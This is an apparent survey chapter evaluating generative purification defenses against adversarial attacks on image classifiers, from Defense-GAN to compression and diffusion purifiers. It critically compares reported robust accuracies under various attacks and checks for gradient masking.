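The assumption that x′ is also within η of its purified version needs a justification, such as a rule that rejects images too far from the range. Without such a rule, a perfect projection guarantees only that the distance is at most η + ε, because G(z) is within that distance of x′. The bound then becomes 2η + 2ε, which Jalal and colleagues use as a limit in one of their training formulas. Setting η to zero gives 2ε, the same bound as in the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues.

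A small maximum would guarantee that no allowed attack on any image within η of the range could change the classifier's output much after purification, and therefore that no attack could change the label of a confidently classified image. This would hold whatever method the attacker used, because the bound comes from geometry. But the guarantee requires the true maximum, and gradient search finds only a lower bound, so if the overpowered attack fails to find a bad pair, that is evidence of robustness but not a proof.

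The maximum can be large even if no real image can be successfully attacked. Suppose the range consists of two images on a line, A at 0 and B at 1.5, with different labels, and let η = ε = 0.5. The pair is exactly 2η + ε apart, so the overpowered attack finds it. A real image at 0.5 would be vulnerable because its closest generated image is A, but moving it to 1.0 makes B the closest. A real image at 0 would be safe because the attacker can move it only to 0.5, where A is still the closest. We can't infer from the pair where the real images are, and the generator may also produce pairs that don't resemble any real photograph.

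Jalal and colleagues ran the attack on a gender classifier for CelebA portraits. They set the limit (2η + ε)² to about 2.46, which corresponds to a typical difference of 3.6 out of 255 brightness steps per color value. After 10,000 steps, 93% of the image pairs counted as close enough, but the researchers allowed a mean squared difference of up to 2.5 times the limit they had set. Of those pairs, 57% received different labels. Many differed in small but meaningful ways, such as facial hair or how wide the eyes were open.

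"The Robust Manifold Defense" reports that the simple Invert-and-Classify defense had 84% accuracy on clean images, 62% to 82% under standard attacks, including PGD, and 0% under the overpowered attack. But the paper also says that the complete defense gave both images in every pair the same label, and attributes this to errors in the projection step. The two statements are compatible only if the 0% describes an idealized defense that returns images unchanged when they are already in the generator's range. The 0% is then a result about the classifier within that range, much like the first latent attack on Defense-GAN, and doesn't show that the complete defense failed on every image.

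### An attack that allows for projection errors

Jalal and colleagues then modified the attack to work on the real Defense-GAN. They fixed one of the two images as a real MNIST test image x, searched for a single latent code, and added random noise to imitate the defense's errors. The attack solves

max over z, min over λ ≥ 0 of E[ M(G(z) + στ/‖τ‖) ] + λ · (0.0051 − ‖G(z) − x‖/784).

Here M is the highest score the classifier gives any wrong label minus its score for the correct one, so M is positive when the classifier is wrong. The vector τ is random Gaussian noise, which the formula rescales to length σ. The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable penalty for exceeding the distance limit. The algorithm works as follows:

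1. Find the code whose generated image is closest to x. Start z there and set λ to 1,000.
2. Make 100 copies of G(z), and add noise of length σ in a different random direction to each.
3. Calculate M for each noisy copy and add up the results, then add the term containing λ.
4. Adjust z to raise this total, and adjust λ to lower it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. Then restart from the same initial code, and after several such runs keep the image with the highest average M.

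The opposite adjustments in step 4 enforce the limit. When G(z) is too far from x, the bracket after λ is negative, so raising λ lowers the total. The penalty grows until it moves G(z) back toward x. When G(z) is within the limit, λ shrinks and the search focuses on fooling the classifier. Every run starts from the same code, so the restarts differ only in the noise they draw.

Starting the search at the inverse of x places it near the original image, with most of the allowed distance still available. A random starting code would usually give a different-looking digit, far outside the limit.

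The noise serves the same purpose as EOT against a randomized defense, but the attacker never has to run the defense during the optimization. If Defense-GAN receives G(z) and returns a slightly different image, the attack succeeds only if the classifier gets that image wrong too. Averaging over noisy copies therefore favors codes whose images stay misclassified under small changes over codes whose images are just past the decision boundary.

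Isotropic noise is a crude model of these errors. Defense-GAN always returns an image in its generator's range, so its errors lie along that range, whereas the noise is spread across all 784 dimensions. If the range has 100 dimensions, only about 36% of the noise's length lies along it. An attacker may therefore need noise much longer than the errors it models.

Jalal and colleagues tested two versions of the defense. They ran the first, which Athalye and colleagues had attacked, with 20,000 search steps and 20 random starts, and noise of length σ = 0.5 was enough to reduce accuracy to 3%. The second used the original settings of Samangouei and colleagues, 200 steps and ten starts, and repeated purifications of the same image varied more. Jalal and colleagues therefore tried six noise lengths from 1 to 3.5 for each image, and accuracy fell to 5%.

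| Attack on Defense-GAN (MNIST) | Search steps in the defense | Distortion limit per pixel | Accuracy left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini-Wagner through the unrolled search | 200 | none stated | 91.6% to 98.9% |
| BPDA | 20,000 | 0.0051 | 55% |
| Latent search with noise, σ = 0.5 | 20,000 | 0.0051 | 3% |
| Latent search with noise, σ from 1 to 3.5 | 200 | 0.0051 | 5% |

Most of the accuracy that remained after the BPDA attack was therefore due to that attack's weakness. The noise probably explains why the latent search now worked on the real defense, but the new attack also had a different objective. It tried to make the classifier as wrong as possible within a fixed limit on the size of the change, whereas the earlier search tried to keep the change small. Making the classifier wrong by a larger margin would have helped the images stay misclassified after projection even without noise,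 and the reported results don't separate the two effects.

The 5% figure may also be slightly low. If an attacker tries six noise lengths on a randomized defense and counts the image as broken when any of them succeeds, a few successes may come from unlucky random draws by the defense. This couldn't plausibly explain a 50-point drop, and the 3% result used a single noise length.

The longer search did not help the defense, which fits the earlier suggestion that Defense-GAN benefited from its own inaccuracy. An accurate search returns in-range images almost unchanged, so the attacker needs less noise to prepare for it. *The Robust Manifold Defense* then uses the overpowered attack in adversarial training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) treats this work as having broken Defense-GAN.

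### Is the MNIST budget too generous?

The limit of 0.0051 corresponds to a Euclidean length of about 4.0. This is 2.8 times the average change that fools the undefended classifier and 1.9 times the average in the first latent search. A change of this size is equivalent to turning 16 pixels from black to white, or to changing every pixel by 36 of the 255 brightness steps.

Athalye and colleagues give 0.0051 as the maximum distortion among their successful attacks, while Jalal and colleagues call it an average but apply it as a limit to each image. Both attacks worked within the same range of distortions if 0.0051 was a maximum, but if it was an average, some of the BPDA attack's changes were larger than the latent attack allowed. In either case, a larger limit doesn't explain the fall from 55% to 3%.

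With a budget this large, some successful images may not be true adversarial examples. Sixteen pixels could be enough to close the top of a 4 and make it look like a 9. The latent search may be especially likely to find such changes, because the generator learned to draw all ten digits and can move smoothly from one to another. Stutz and colleagues exclude these cases from their definition of an on-manifold adversarial example, which must still be more likely to belong to its original class than to any other. They enforced this by training a separate generative model for each class, which Defense-GAN doesn't do. The papers on Defense-GAN show attacked digits that remain readable, but pictures of a few successes can't establish how many of the 97% would meet that requirement.

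At a length of 4.0, an undefended classifier would do about as badly as Defense-GAN, so the 3% result doesn't show that projection adds nothing. At 1.5, where many attacks on the bare classifier already succeed, Defense-GAN might still protect a substantial share of images. Jalal and colleagues tested adversarially trained classifiers at lengths of 1.5 and 2.5, where a standard PGD-trained network kept about 90% and 76% accuracy. They give no figures for Defense-GAN at those lengths, so its 3% at 4.0 can't be compared with the results for adversarial training.

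The objection about the budget is much weaker as a defense of the original claims. Samangouei and colleagues claimed success against a Carlini-Wagner attack with no stated distance limit, and against FGSM changes with Euclidean lengths of up to 8.4. FGSM has a different kind of limit, so the lengths aren't directly comparable, but an attack of length 4.0 is within the scale of distortion at which they presented the defense as effective. The objection also doesn't apply to the first latent search, since it found misclassified images inside the generator's range at an average length of 2.12.

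The same uncertainty about size affects newer latent attacks on photographs. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) altered images through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They optimized the latent code to fool one classifier, without modeling any purifier, and then tested the images against other systems. Between 63.9% and 88.1% of the images succeeded against DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, depending on the classifier used to build them. The best competing attack reached 35.5% to 44.8%. Shaar and colleagues attribute the advantage to smooth changes that follow the picture's content, which are harder for a purifier to separate from the original.

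The attack penalized changes above its nominal limit of 16/255 per pixel value but did not forbid them. For images built with one of the classifiers, the reported image quality corresponds to a typical error of about 20/255, above that limit. Passing an unattacked image through the autoencoder already causes an error of about 13/255. In a small study, eight people judged only 19% of the attacked images to be unmodified, compared with 91.5% of clean ones. Changes that a generative model can produce do seem to survive purification unusually well, but part of this attack's success may come from changes larger than its stated limit.

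## Attempts to repair GAN defenses

The attacks on Defense-GAN showed that its search doesn't stop attacks and that its generator can produce adversarial examples. Some researchers have since improved the search or replaced the generator so that purified images would match clean ones more closely. Others trained the purifier so that the classifier would label its output correctly, or trained the classifier to withstand the changes that remain after purification. The reported gains are often large, but many were measured against attacks that leave out the purifier or approximate its gradient poorly.

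### A better starting point for the search

Defense-GAN starts its search from ten random latent codes because gradient descent often gets stuck. InvGAN, introduced in *Invert and Defend* (Lin, Samangouei and colleagues, 2019), instead adds an encoder network, I, that estimates an image's latent code. It searches only once, starting from I(x), the estimate for image x, and runs for 1,000 steps in the main defense experiments.

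The encoder learns from generated images alone. For each training example, the researchers draw a code z, generate G(z), encode that image, and generate a second image from the recovered code. The encoder's training loss is

ℓ_adv + 100 · ℓ_image + ℓ_code.

Here ℓ_code is the distance between the original and recovered codes, and ℓ_image is the distance between the two images, except that it stops falling once they are closer than a set threshold. The term ℓ_adv falls as the two images become harder for a discriminator to tell apart. The paper also proves that the encoder approximately inverts the generator with high probability. But the theorem covers only generated images, not attacked ones, and its bound holds only if the allowed error exceeds the typical distance between two random codes.

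The encoder does produce more recognizable images. On CIFAR-10, a classifier correctly labeled 59% of InvGAN's reconstructions after 200 search steps, compared with 44% for an ordinary search of the same length. But the ordinary search had the smaller mean squared pixel error, 0.03 compared with 0.08. This is awkward for a defense that purifies an image by finding its closest match, since the closer reconstructions were harder to classify.

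The encoder reached 59% without search steps. Lin and colleagues kept the search partly because it offers "security against common end-to-end attacks". InvGAN therefore still relies on Defense-GAN's assumption that attackers cannot get gradients through the search.

The next table gives accuracy in percent. The researchers computed the FGSM and Carlini-Wagner attacks on the classifier alone, with an FGSM budget of 0.3. The fourth attack follows the gradient of f(G(I(x))), which passes through the encoder, generator and classifier but not the search.

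| Attack | MNIST: no defense | MNIST: Defense-GAN | MNIST: InvGAN | Fashion-MNIST: no defense | Fashion-MNIST: Defense-GAN | Fashion-MNIST: InvGAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99 | 98 | 99 | 92 | 81 | 88 |
| FGSM | 18 | 83 | 78 | 6 | 34 | 28 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1 | 96 | 99 | 6 | 80 | 87 |
| Through the encoder | 72 | 92 | 92 | 41 | 54 | 49 |
| BPDA | – | 79 | 87 | – | 59 | 71 |

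The BPDA row is the best evidence for InvGAN, but the paper doesn't state the attack's budget or the differentiable approximation it used. The same attack left Defense-GAN with 79% accuracy on MNIST, far above the 55% that Athalye and colleagues had reached with BPDA, so this version of the attack was probably weak or tightly limited. The paper also doesn't report testing InvGAN against a latent search with added noise, the method that had worked best against Defense-GAN.

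The FGSM row gives a stricter upper limit of 28% on InvGAN's robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 0.3, because an attacker with full access can also use the images computed on the classifier alone. Defense-GAN's accuracy in the same test is 34%.

On CIFAR-10, InvGAN raised clean accuracy from Defense-GAN's 44% to 66%, still far below the undefended classifier's 95%. Lin and colleagues left the BPDA results for CIFAR-10 and CelebA out of their main comparison because the attack made very large changes to the images, which they took as a sign that small changes rarely fool InvGAN. But an attack with no firm limit on the size of its changes can make large ones even where small ones would work. Repeating the attack with changes limited to 8/255 would have given a usable figure.

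They also built a detector that compares the classifier's internal features before and after purification. On MNIST, it separated BPDA images from clean ones with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the paper doesn't describe any attempt to evade the detector the way Carlini and Wagner had evaded MagNet's.

### Searching the latent space of a stronger generator

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds*, kept the search but replaced the GAN with a consistency model. Consistency models are related to diffusion models and can turn random noise into an image in a single step. Their defense, CMAP, starts from several random codes, adjusts them all to match the input, classifies the resulting images and takes a vote.

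CMAP minimizes the average absolute pixel difference between the generated images and the input, and rewards structural similarity. It also penalizes the codes if their mean and variance differ from those of the noise the model was trained on. The search runs for 200 steps on CIFAR-10 and 300 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

Switching to a consistency model addresses the premise that the generator's range covers clean images, but it weakens the premise that adversarial changes lie outside that range. A consistency model's code has as many numbers as the image, 3,072 on CIFAR-10, so its range need not be a thin surface. In the two-pixel example, if the range filled the whole plane, the closest image to any input would be the input itself, and projection would remove nothing. Zhang and colleagues observed that with too many steps, the purified image increasingly resembles the attacked one,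 including the adversarial noise. CMAP's protection must therefore come largely from stopping early, the penalty on the codes and the vote.

Zhang and colleagues argue that gradient attacks struggle because changes to the input "cannot directly influence the latent space optimization". But the search compares its images with the input at every step, so the input influences every update, and the derivative exists and accumulates through the steps much as it does in Defense-GAN. In their main tests, they used a substitute gradient, computed by simulating a diffusion model's denoising process.

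With this gradient and a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CMAP kept 74.6% accuracy against PGD with EOT and 78.7% against AutoAttack, compared with 88.7% on clean images. At 16/255, accuracy fell to 64.5% under PGD but was 80.7% under AutoAttack. The two-point rise is within the noise of the experiment, but a working attack should do more damage with twice the budget. Against DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, AutoAttack at 16/255 reduced accuracy to 21.4%. The gradient probably suits DiffPure better than it suits CMAP because it is taken from a diffusion process.

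The choice of settings also favored the defense slightly. The substitute gradient depends on how much noise the simulated process starts from. The researchers chose a level that balanced success against the bare classifier with success against the full pipeline, although an attacker who wants to fool the pipeline has no reason to care about the bare classifier. On CIFAR-10, PGD fooled the pipeline on 23.8% of images at that level and on 28.0% at the next one.

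Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack for CMAP. It starts from the codes that CMAP finds for the clean image and adjusts them to increase the classifier's loss while keeping the image within the perturbation budget. They describe the attack as a serious challenge that CMAP still withstands well. But the attack measures the classifier's error on the altered image before purification and ignores the changes that CMAP's search will introduce. The first latent attack on Defense-GAN also ignored such changes and failed, while a later one that allowed for projection errors succeeded. CMAP's success against the simpler kind of attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

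### Training the purifier to help the classifier

A purified image can look realistic and still get the wrong label. Several defenses therefore train the purifier on the classifier's errors.

*MAD-VAE* (Morlock and Wang, 2020) tests two additions to the training loss of Defense-VAE, a purifier that replaces Defense-GAN's search with one pass through a variational autoencoder (VAE). The VAE encodes an image as a distribution over latent codes, then decodes a sample from it. The first addition penalizes reconstructions that a fixed classifier mislabels. The second pulls the codes for each digit toward a common center and pushes the centers apart.

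The table shows percent accuracy on MNIST. The PGD and Carlini-Wagner images were almost certainly computed on the classifier alone, since they reduce the bare classifier's accuracy to below 1% and hardly affect any version of the purifier. The last row uses the latent search of Jalal and colleagues.

| Attack | Plain Defense-VAE | With classification loss | With clustering loss | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
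| PGD | 97.3 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 98.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97.7 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 99.1 |
| Latent search | 44.4 | 38.6 | 43.5 | 38.9 |

Every change that strengthened the defense against the first two attacks weakened it against the latent search. The classification loss gave the best result under PGD and the worst under the latent search, so someone who ran only oblivious attacks would have chosen the weakest version.

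Morlock and Wang suggest that the latent search moves codes toward the clusters of other digits, so the decoded images resemble those digits. Some of the attack's successes may then be images whose true label has changed. That would make all the accuracies in the last row too low, but it doesn't explain why the modified versions did worse than the plain one.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, used a GAN that fills in missing parts of pictures. In the version that performed best, the defense works as follows:

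1. Add random noise to the image and blank out a quarter of its patches at random.
2. Have the GAN repaint the image.
3. Give the result to an ordinarily trained classifier.

They started with a pretrained GAN and continued training it on FGSM examples, with the classifier's weights frozen. The new loss is

L_GAN + 0.1 · CE(y, f(g(t(x′)))),

where x′ is the attacked image, t is the random noise and masking, g is the GAN, f is the classifier, and CE is the classification loss. L_GAN contains the usual contest with a discriminator and a term for the difference between the output and the input. As the paper prints that term, the input is the attacked image x′, so the loss doesn't directly ask the purifier to recover the clean image. Lin and colleagues accept that the purifier may reproduce some of the adversarial change, as long as the classifier gives the right label. In effect, the purifier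 becomes the trainable first half of an adversarially trained network whose second half is fixed.

On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, this adversarial training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.6% to 72.9%. The classifier would score close to zero without the purifier, so most of the 72.9% comes from the original GAN and the random masking. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training raised accuracy by only 4.7 points.

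The paper doesn't specify whether AutoAttack's gradients passed through the GAN. For its more detailed comparisons, it describes using BPDA with the purifier's gradient set to 1, as if the purifier were the identity function. This is an odd choice because an attacker can differentiate a one-pass GAN exactly, and a risky one because this purifier alters images so heavily.

Some of the improvement may come from the purifier producing images that are easier to classify, rather than from added robustness. With a smaller classifier, adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 84.2% to 90.0%. Accuracy under PGD with EOT and a Euclidean budget of 1.0 rose by nearly the same amount, from 63.1% to 68.8%. A version that masks patches without adding noise gives clearer evidence of added robustness. Its clean accuracy stayed at 93.4%, while its accuracy under the same attack rose from 15.0% to 22.5%.

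GANs are still attractive for this kind of training because they are fast. Lin and colleagues report that generating 1,000 images and fine-tuning on them took 62 seconds with the GAN and 144 minutes with a diffusion model.

### The same training under exact gradients

In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) applied AToP's idea to purifiers that, instead of using a GAN, hide some patches of an image and predict them from the rest. Adversarial changes make the predictions worse, so the defense uses PGD, normally an attack method, to adjust the input in small steps that reduce the prediction error. The researchers tried a masked autoencoder and MaskDiT, a diffusion model trained on partly hidden images, then fine-tuned both with a classification loss.

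Their main attack used exact gradients through both the purifier and the classifier, with 200 PGD steps and 20 random draws per step. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised MaskDiT's accuracy from 50.6% to 62.1% and the masked autoencoder's from 40.5% to 45.2%. Training a purifier on classification errors can therefore help against a real end-to-end attack, though the resulting accuracies are much lower than those for AToP.

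The choice of attack made a larger difference than the fine-tuning. The same fine-tuned MaskDiT purifier scored 62.1% under the exact attack, 75.8% under AutoAttack and 85.4% under BPDA. The exact attack gives the tightest upper limit of the three, and its 62.1% is slightly below the 63.4% of the best adversarially trained classifier in Dou and colleagues' table, which uses the same classifier architecture and budget. Dou and colleagues compare that 63.4% with the purifier's AutoAttack score instead, which makes the purifier appear more than 12 points ahead. On this evidence, purification hasn't overtaken adversarial training, although the purifier results come from a sample of 512 images.

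Only part of the gain from fine-tuning seems to carry over to other classifiers. In front of a larger network, MaskDiT scored 52.1% without fine-tuning, 58.4% when fine-tuned with the smaller network, and 63.9% when apparently fine-tuned with the larger one. About half of the gain therefore came from fitting the purifier to a particular classifier. This weakens one of the original arguments for purification, that a single purifier could protect any classifier.

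Dou and colleagues also tried an attack that aimed both to fool the classifier and to keep the purifier's prediction error low. In principle, the purifier would then have nothing to correct. But this attack was weaker than the one that followed the exact gradient, and they concluded that the two aims conflict. CMAP's custom attack has a similar design, combining the purifier's own objective with the classifier's loss. An attack designed for a particular defense is not necessarily stronger than a standard attack that uses the correct gradient.

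### Using the generator only for training

Jalal and colleagues responded to the failure of projection by removing it. Their Robust Manifold Defense uses a generator to find training examples and then leaves it out of the finished system. The training objective is

min over θ of μ · max over z, z′ of L(C(G(z)), C(G(z′))) + (1 − μ) · average of L(y, C(x)),

with ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + 2ε. Here C is the classifier with weights θ, and μ sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is the overpowered attack on pairs of generated images, with η and ε as before, and the second is ordinary training on labeled images.

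The attack now searches over two short codes instead of every pixel, and Jalal and colleagues expected this to make useful examples easier to find. It also gives the classifier new images to train on. They had noticed that standard adversarial training eventually reached 100% robust accuracy on its training images but leveled off near 90% on the test set.

For MNIST, they used a VAE as the generator and started with a classifier already trained with PGD for 200 epochs. They then took one training step on 50 generated pairs, ran five more epochs of PGD training, and repeated this cycle about ten times. With too many generated pairs, the classifier could overfit to the generator's flaws and guess on real digits.

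The test used PGD on real MNIST images, with no projection. This was the right end-to-end attack because the finished system is just a classifier. The table gives percent accuracy after 40 steps. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness.

| Euclidean budget | PGD training | TRADES | Robust Manifold Defense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 89.93 | 91.88 | 96.26 |
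| 2.5 | 76.09 | 69.59 | 95.21 |

Standard PGD training accounts for most of the robustness at 1.5. Adding the generated images raised robust accuracy by about six points, and extra epochs alone probably don't explain this gain, since robust accuracy on the test set had leveled off long before. The generator therefore seems to have helped as a source of training data, so the result doesn't support projection as a defense.

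The second row is harder to believe. When the budget rises from 1.5 to 2.5, the other two classifiers lose 14 and 22 points, while this one loses only one, even though its PGD training never went beyond 1.5. Increasing the attack from 40 to 100 steps hardly changed the result. The classifier may be that robust, but training can also produce a network with misleading gradients, and more steps of the same attack wouldn't reveal that. The MNIST comparison contains only PGD results, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

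The researchers also trained their CelebA gender classifier against the overpowered attack, which reduced the share of valid pairs that received different labels from 57% to 22%. But the test used the same attack as the training, and that attack searched only among generated portraits.

### Purifying in front of a robust classifier

CARSO, introduced in *Carefully Blending Adversarial Training, Purification, and Aggregation Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2023), combines a purifier with an adversarially trained classifier. The classifier first processes the suspect image, and the purifier receives the activity of the classifier's internal layers instead of the image. The decoder of a VAE uses this activity to generate eight possible clean versions of the image. The same classifier then scores all eight, and CARSO combines the scores.

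CARSO uses a VAE because its decoder is exactly differentiable, although VAEs make less realistic images than newer generators. This let its designers attack the whole system end to end with a version of AutoAttack for randomized defenses, averaging 20 random draws per step. The table gives accuracy in percent at a budget of 8/255. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Dataset | Clean: classifier alone | Clean: CARSO | Attacked: classifier alone | Attacked: CARSO |
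| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.16 | 86.86 | 67.73 | 76.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.85 | 68.06 | 39.18 | 66.65 |
| TinyImageNet | 65.19 | 56.32 | 31.30 | 53.56 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone accounts for 67.7 of CARSO's 76.1 points of robust accuracy. The purifier and the combined vote add the other 8.4 points but lower clean accuracy by 5.3 points. CARSO also scored 76.9% in a second test, which used PGD with EOT. A competing diffusion purifier fell from 78.1% under AutoAttack to 66.4% in that kind of test, so CARSO's CIFAR-10 result looks more dependable than many in this field.

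The results on the other two datasets raise doubts. Under attack, CARSO loses almost 11 points on CIFAR-10 but only 1.4 on CIFAR-100 and 2.8 on TinyImageNet, while the classifier alone loses 24 points on CIFAR-10 and about 34 on each of the harder datasets. It would be surprising if a purifier that struggles to reproduce complex images removed nearly all of the attacker's advantage on those datasets. It is plausible that the attack partly failed instead.

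The rule for combining the eight scores could cause such a failure. CARSO gives class i a probability proportional to

exp( Σ over α of exp(lᵢ^α) ),

where lᵢ^α is the classifier's raw score for class i on reconstruction α. Suppose the correct class scores 5 on every reconstruction and the runner-up scores 3. The two sums then differ by about 1,026, and the runner-up's probability is around e^−1026, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. A loss based on these probabilities would give the attacker no gradient, even if a small change could alter the scores. One of AutoAttack's two losses here uses differences between scores and may avoid the problem, depending on whether it receives the scores before or after this conversion. An attacker could also sidestep the rule by optimizing the average raw scores.

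The CARSO paper acknowledges that the combination rule needs further study. It reports a check for gradient masking that raised the attack budget to 0.95, where accuracy fell below 5% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on CIFAR-100. This rules out a complete absence of useful gradients. But a budget of 0.95 lets an attacker replace almost the entire image, so even poor gradients could be enough, and the check gives little evidence about gradient masking at a budget of 8/255.

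The comparison with the classifier alone was also uneven. The classifier was tested with the standard AutoAttack suite, which includes Square, an attack that needs no gradients and made up to 5,000 queries per image. CARSO was tested with the randomized version, which omits Square and uses only two gradient attacks, although a gradient-free attack is a natural way to check for this kind of masking.

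## Whether better generators change the result

Defense-GAN used an early GAN that generated small grayscale images of digits and clothes, so its failure may not apply to purifiers with stronger generators. If weak generators caused the failure, better ones should improve accuracy under end-to-end attacks. They do, but stronger attacks have removed much of the apparent gain, and most purifiers are still less accurate under attack than adversarially trained classifiers.

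### Compression models that invent realistic detail

The best evidence that the generator matters comes from the compression purifiers of Räber and colleagues. An encoder reduces a photograph to a compact description, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from it. Neural compression models learn both parts by minimizing

rate + λ · distortion − β · realism.

Rate is the number of bits in the compressed description, and distortion is the distance between the rebuilt picture and the original. Realism is how closely the rebuilt pictures, as a group, match the distribution of natural photographs. If the encoder discards the exact texture of some leaves, a decoder trained for realism invents plausible texture to replace it. Such a decoder might help a defense because it avoids unnatural artifacts that confuse classifiers, and because the invented detail may obscure adversarial noise.

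The researchers attacked these purifiers on ImageNet using PGD through the purifier's own gradients and BPDA, which replaced the purifier in the backward pass with either the identity function or a trained U-Net. They also ran an attack designed only to make the purifier distort the image. For models with an adjustable realism setting, they also used gradients from the same model at other settings. The table shows a ResNet-50 classifier's lowest accuracy, in percent, under any of these attacks.

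| Purifier | Realism | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperprior | Low | 78.73 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| HiFiC | High | 61.53 | 11.83 | 6.65 | 1.80 |
| MRIC | Low | 52.80 | 26.68 | 12.20 | 2.90 |
| MRIC | High | 63.06 | 39.00 | 21.10 | 6.40 |
| CRDR | Low | 46.02 | 16.30 | 8.60 | 2.96 |
| CRDR | High | 61.72 | 34.50 | 21.18 | 7.98 |

Accuracy was higher with high realism in every comparison. With a vision transformer as the classifier, accuracies were lower, but the order was the same at 8/255. HiFiC reached 2.6% and Hyperprior 0%, while CRDR reached 13.9% at its high-realism setting and 7.0% at its low-realism setting.

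Of these models, Räber and colleagues explicitly describe only HiFiC as trained with a GAN. They mention a generator in MRIC and CRDR, which suggests a discriminator but doesn't confirm one. The most direct evidence about GANs is therefore HiFiC's 6.65%, the lowest of the three high-realism results at that budget.

Part of HiFiC's advantage over Hyperprior may simply come from discarding more of the image. Hyperprior hardly changes the images, and the classifier's clean accuracy is 78.7% with it and 80.6% without it. HiFiC lowers clean accuracy far more. CRDR and MRIC offer a fairer test, since each pair of results comes from one model at two realism settings. Greater realism also raises their clean accuracy, but this doesn't explain the whole gain in robustness. At 8/255, CRDR keeps 34% of its clean accuracy at the high setting and 19% at the low one.

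### Checking those results for gradient masking

Hyperprior was a clear case of gradient masking. PGD through its own gradients at 8/255 left accuracy at 78.7%, about the same as with no attack, while using the U-Net stand-in instead reduced accuracy to 0.02%. Replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random noise made almost no difference to the first attack, so the real gradient carried almost no useful information.

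By contrast, attacks on CRDR at high realism worked slightly better at 8/255 with its own gradients than with the U-Net's, and 400 steps of PGD at 16/255 reduced its accuracy to 1.3%. The standard deviation used to measure how unevenly the loss varies around attacked images was 0.05 for the bare classifier, 0.33 for CRDR at low realism and 0.32 at high realism. Realism therefore doesn't seem to add masking, though both versions of CRDR have a much rougher loss surface than the bare classifier.

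These checks support the claim that realism helps, but they don't show that the 21% figure is close to CRDR's true robust accuracy. Most of the PGD attacks ran for only ten steps. Longer attacks on a sample of 5,000 images gave these accuracies for CRDR, in percent:

| PGD steps | 4/255, low realism | 4/255, high realism | 8/255, low realism | 8/255, high realism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
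| 10 | 16.24 | 36.10 | 8.56 | 24.36 |
| 50 | 9.38 | 23.30 | 3.12 | 10.86 |
| 100 | 8.24 | 20.84 | 2.42 | 8.86 |
| 400 | 7.68 | 19.22 | 1.52 | 6.46 |

At 8/255, the longer attack cut the high-realism model's accuracy by almost three-quarters and its lead from 16 points to 5. The evidence that realism helps is stronger at 4/255, where accuracy levels off near 19%, well above the low-realism result. HiFiC's 6.65% also comes from a ten-step attack, so its true robust accuracy is probably lower.

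Other results suggested masking. At 8/255, gradients from a less realistic CRDR setting reduced the high-realism model's accuracy to 21.2%, compared with 24.3% using its own gradients. At 16/255, using the U-Net reduced accuracy to 8.0%, compared with 13.9% using the model's own gradients.

Repeating the purification can make gradient masking much worse. In one test at 8/255, the defense compressed each image with JPEG 50 times. An attack that differentiated through all 50 rounds left 67.9% accuracy, but one that differentiated through a single round left 7.1% against the same defense. The extra computation mainly made the attacker's gradient less useful, much as Defense-GAN's long search did.

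Räber and colleagues also placed CRDR in front of eleven robust classifiers from the RobustBench leaderboard. Without CRDR, the classifiers kept 39% to 51% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Adding it lowered every score by 5 to 8 points and slightly reduced clean accuracy. The researchers suggest that compression removes features that robust classifiers rely on, or that the classifiers have overfit to unprocessed ImageNet photographs and to PGD noise. They didn't test which explanation was right.

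### Diffusion purifiers and the first re-evaluation

Diffusion-based compression can produce even more realistic images, but Räber and colleagues left it out because testing it would have taken too much computation. Other researchers have tested purifiers that use diffusion models without compression.

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. A diffusion purifier starts from the suspect image x and adds only some noise:

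x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image remains. The model then denoises the result, often over dozens of steps. The added noise should swamp the attacker's small change, and with enough of it, attacked and clean images become hard to tell apart. Too much noise also destroys the content that the classifier needs.

DiffPure, the best-known purifier of this kind, appeared in 2022. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), its developers reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. To save memory, they computed gradients with the adjoint method, which depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver.

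Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) replaced the adjoint method with ordinary backpropagation. Where the full process was too long, they used a surrogate that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. The table compares CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent at 8/255. GDMP is a diffusion purifier that steers the denoised image toward the input, ADP is a related method, and DISCO is a purifier that doesn't use diffusion.

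| Purifier | Earlier gradient method | Accuracy with earlier method | Accuracy under Lee and Kim's attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffPure | Adjoint | 74.38 | 46.84 |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.91 | 33.48 |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.18 | 0.00 |

The result depended on the choice of attack as well as the gradient. With the improved gradients, DiffPure's accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack and 46.8% under PGD with EOT.

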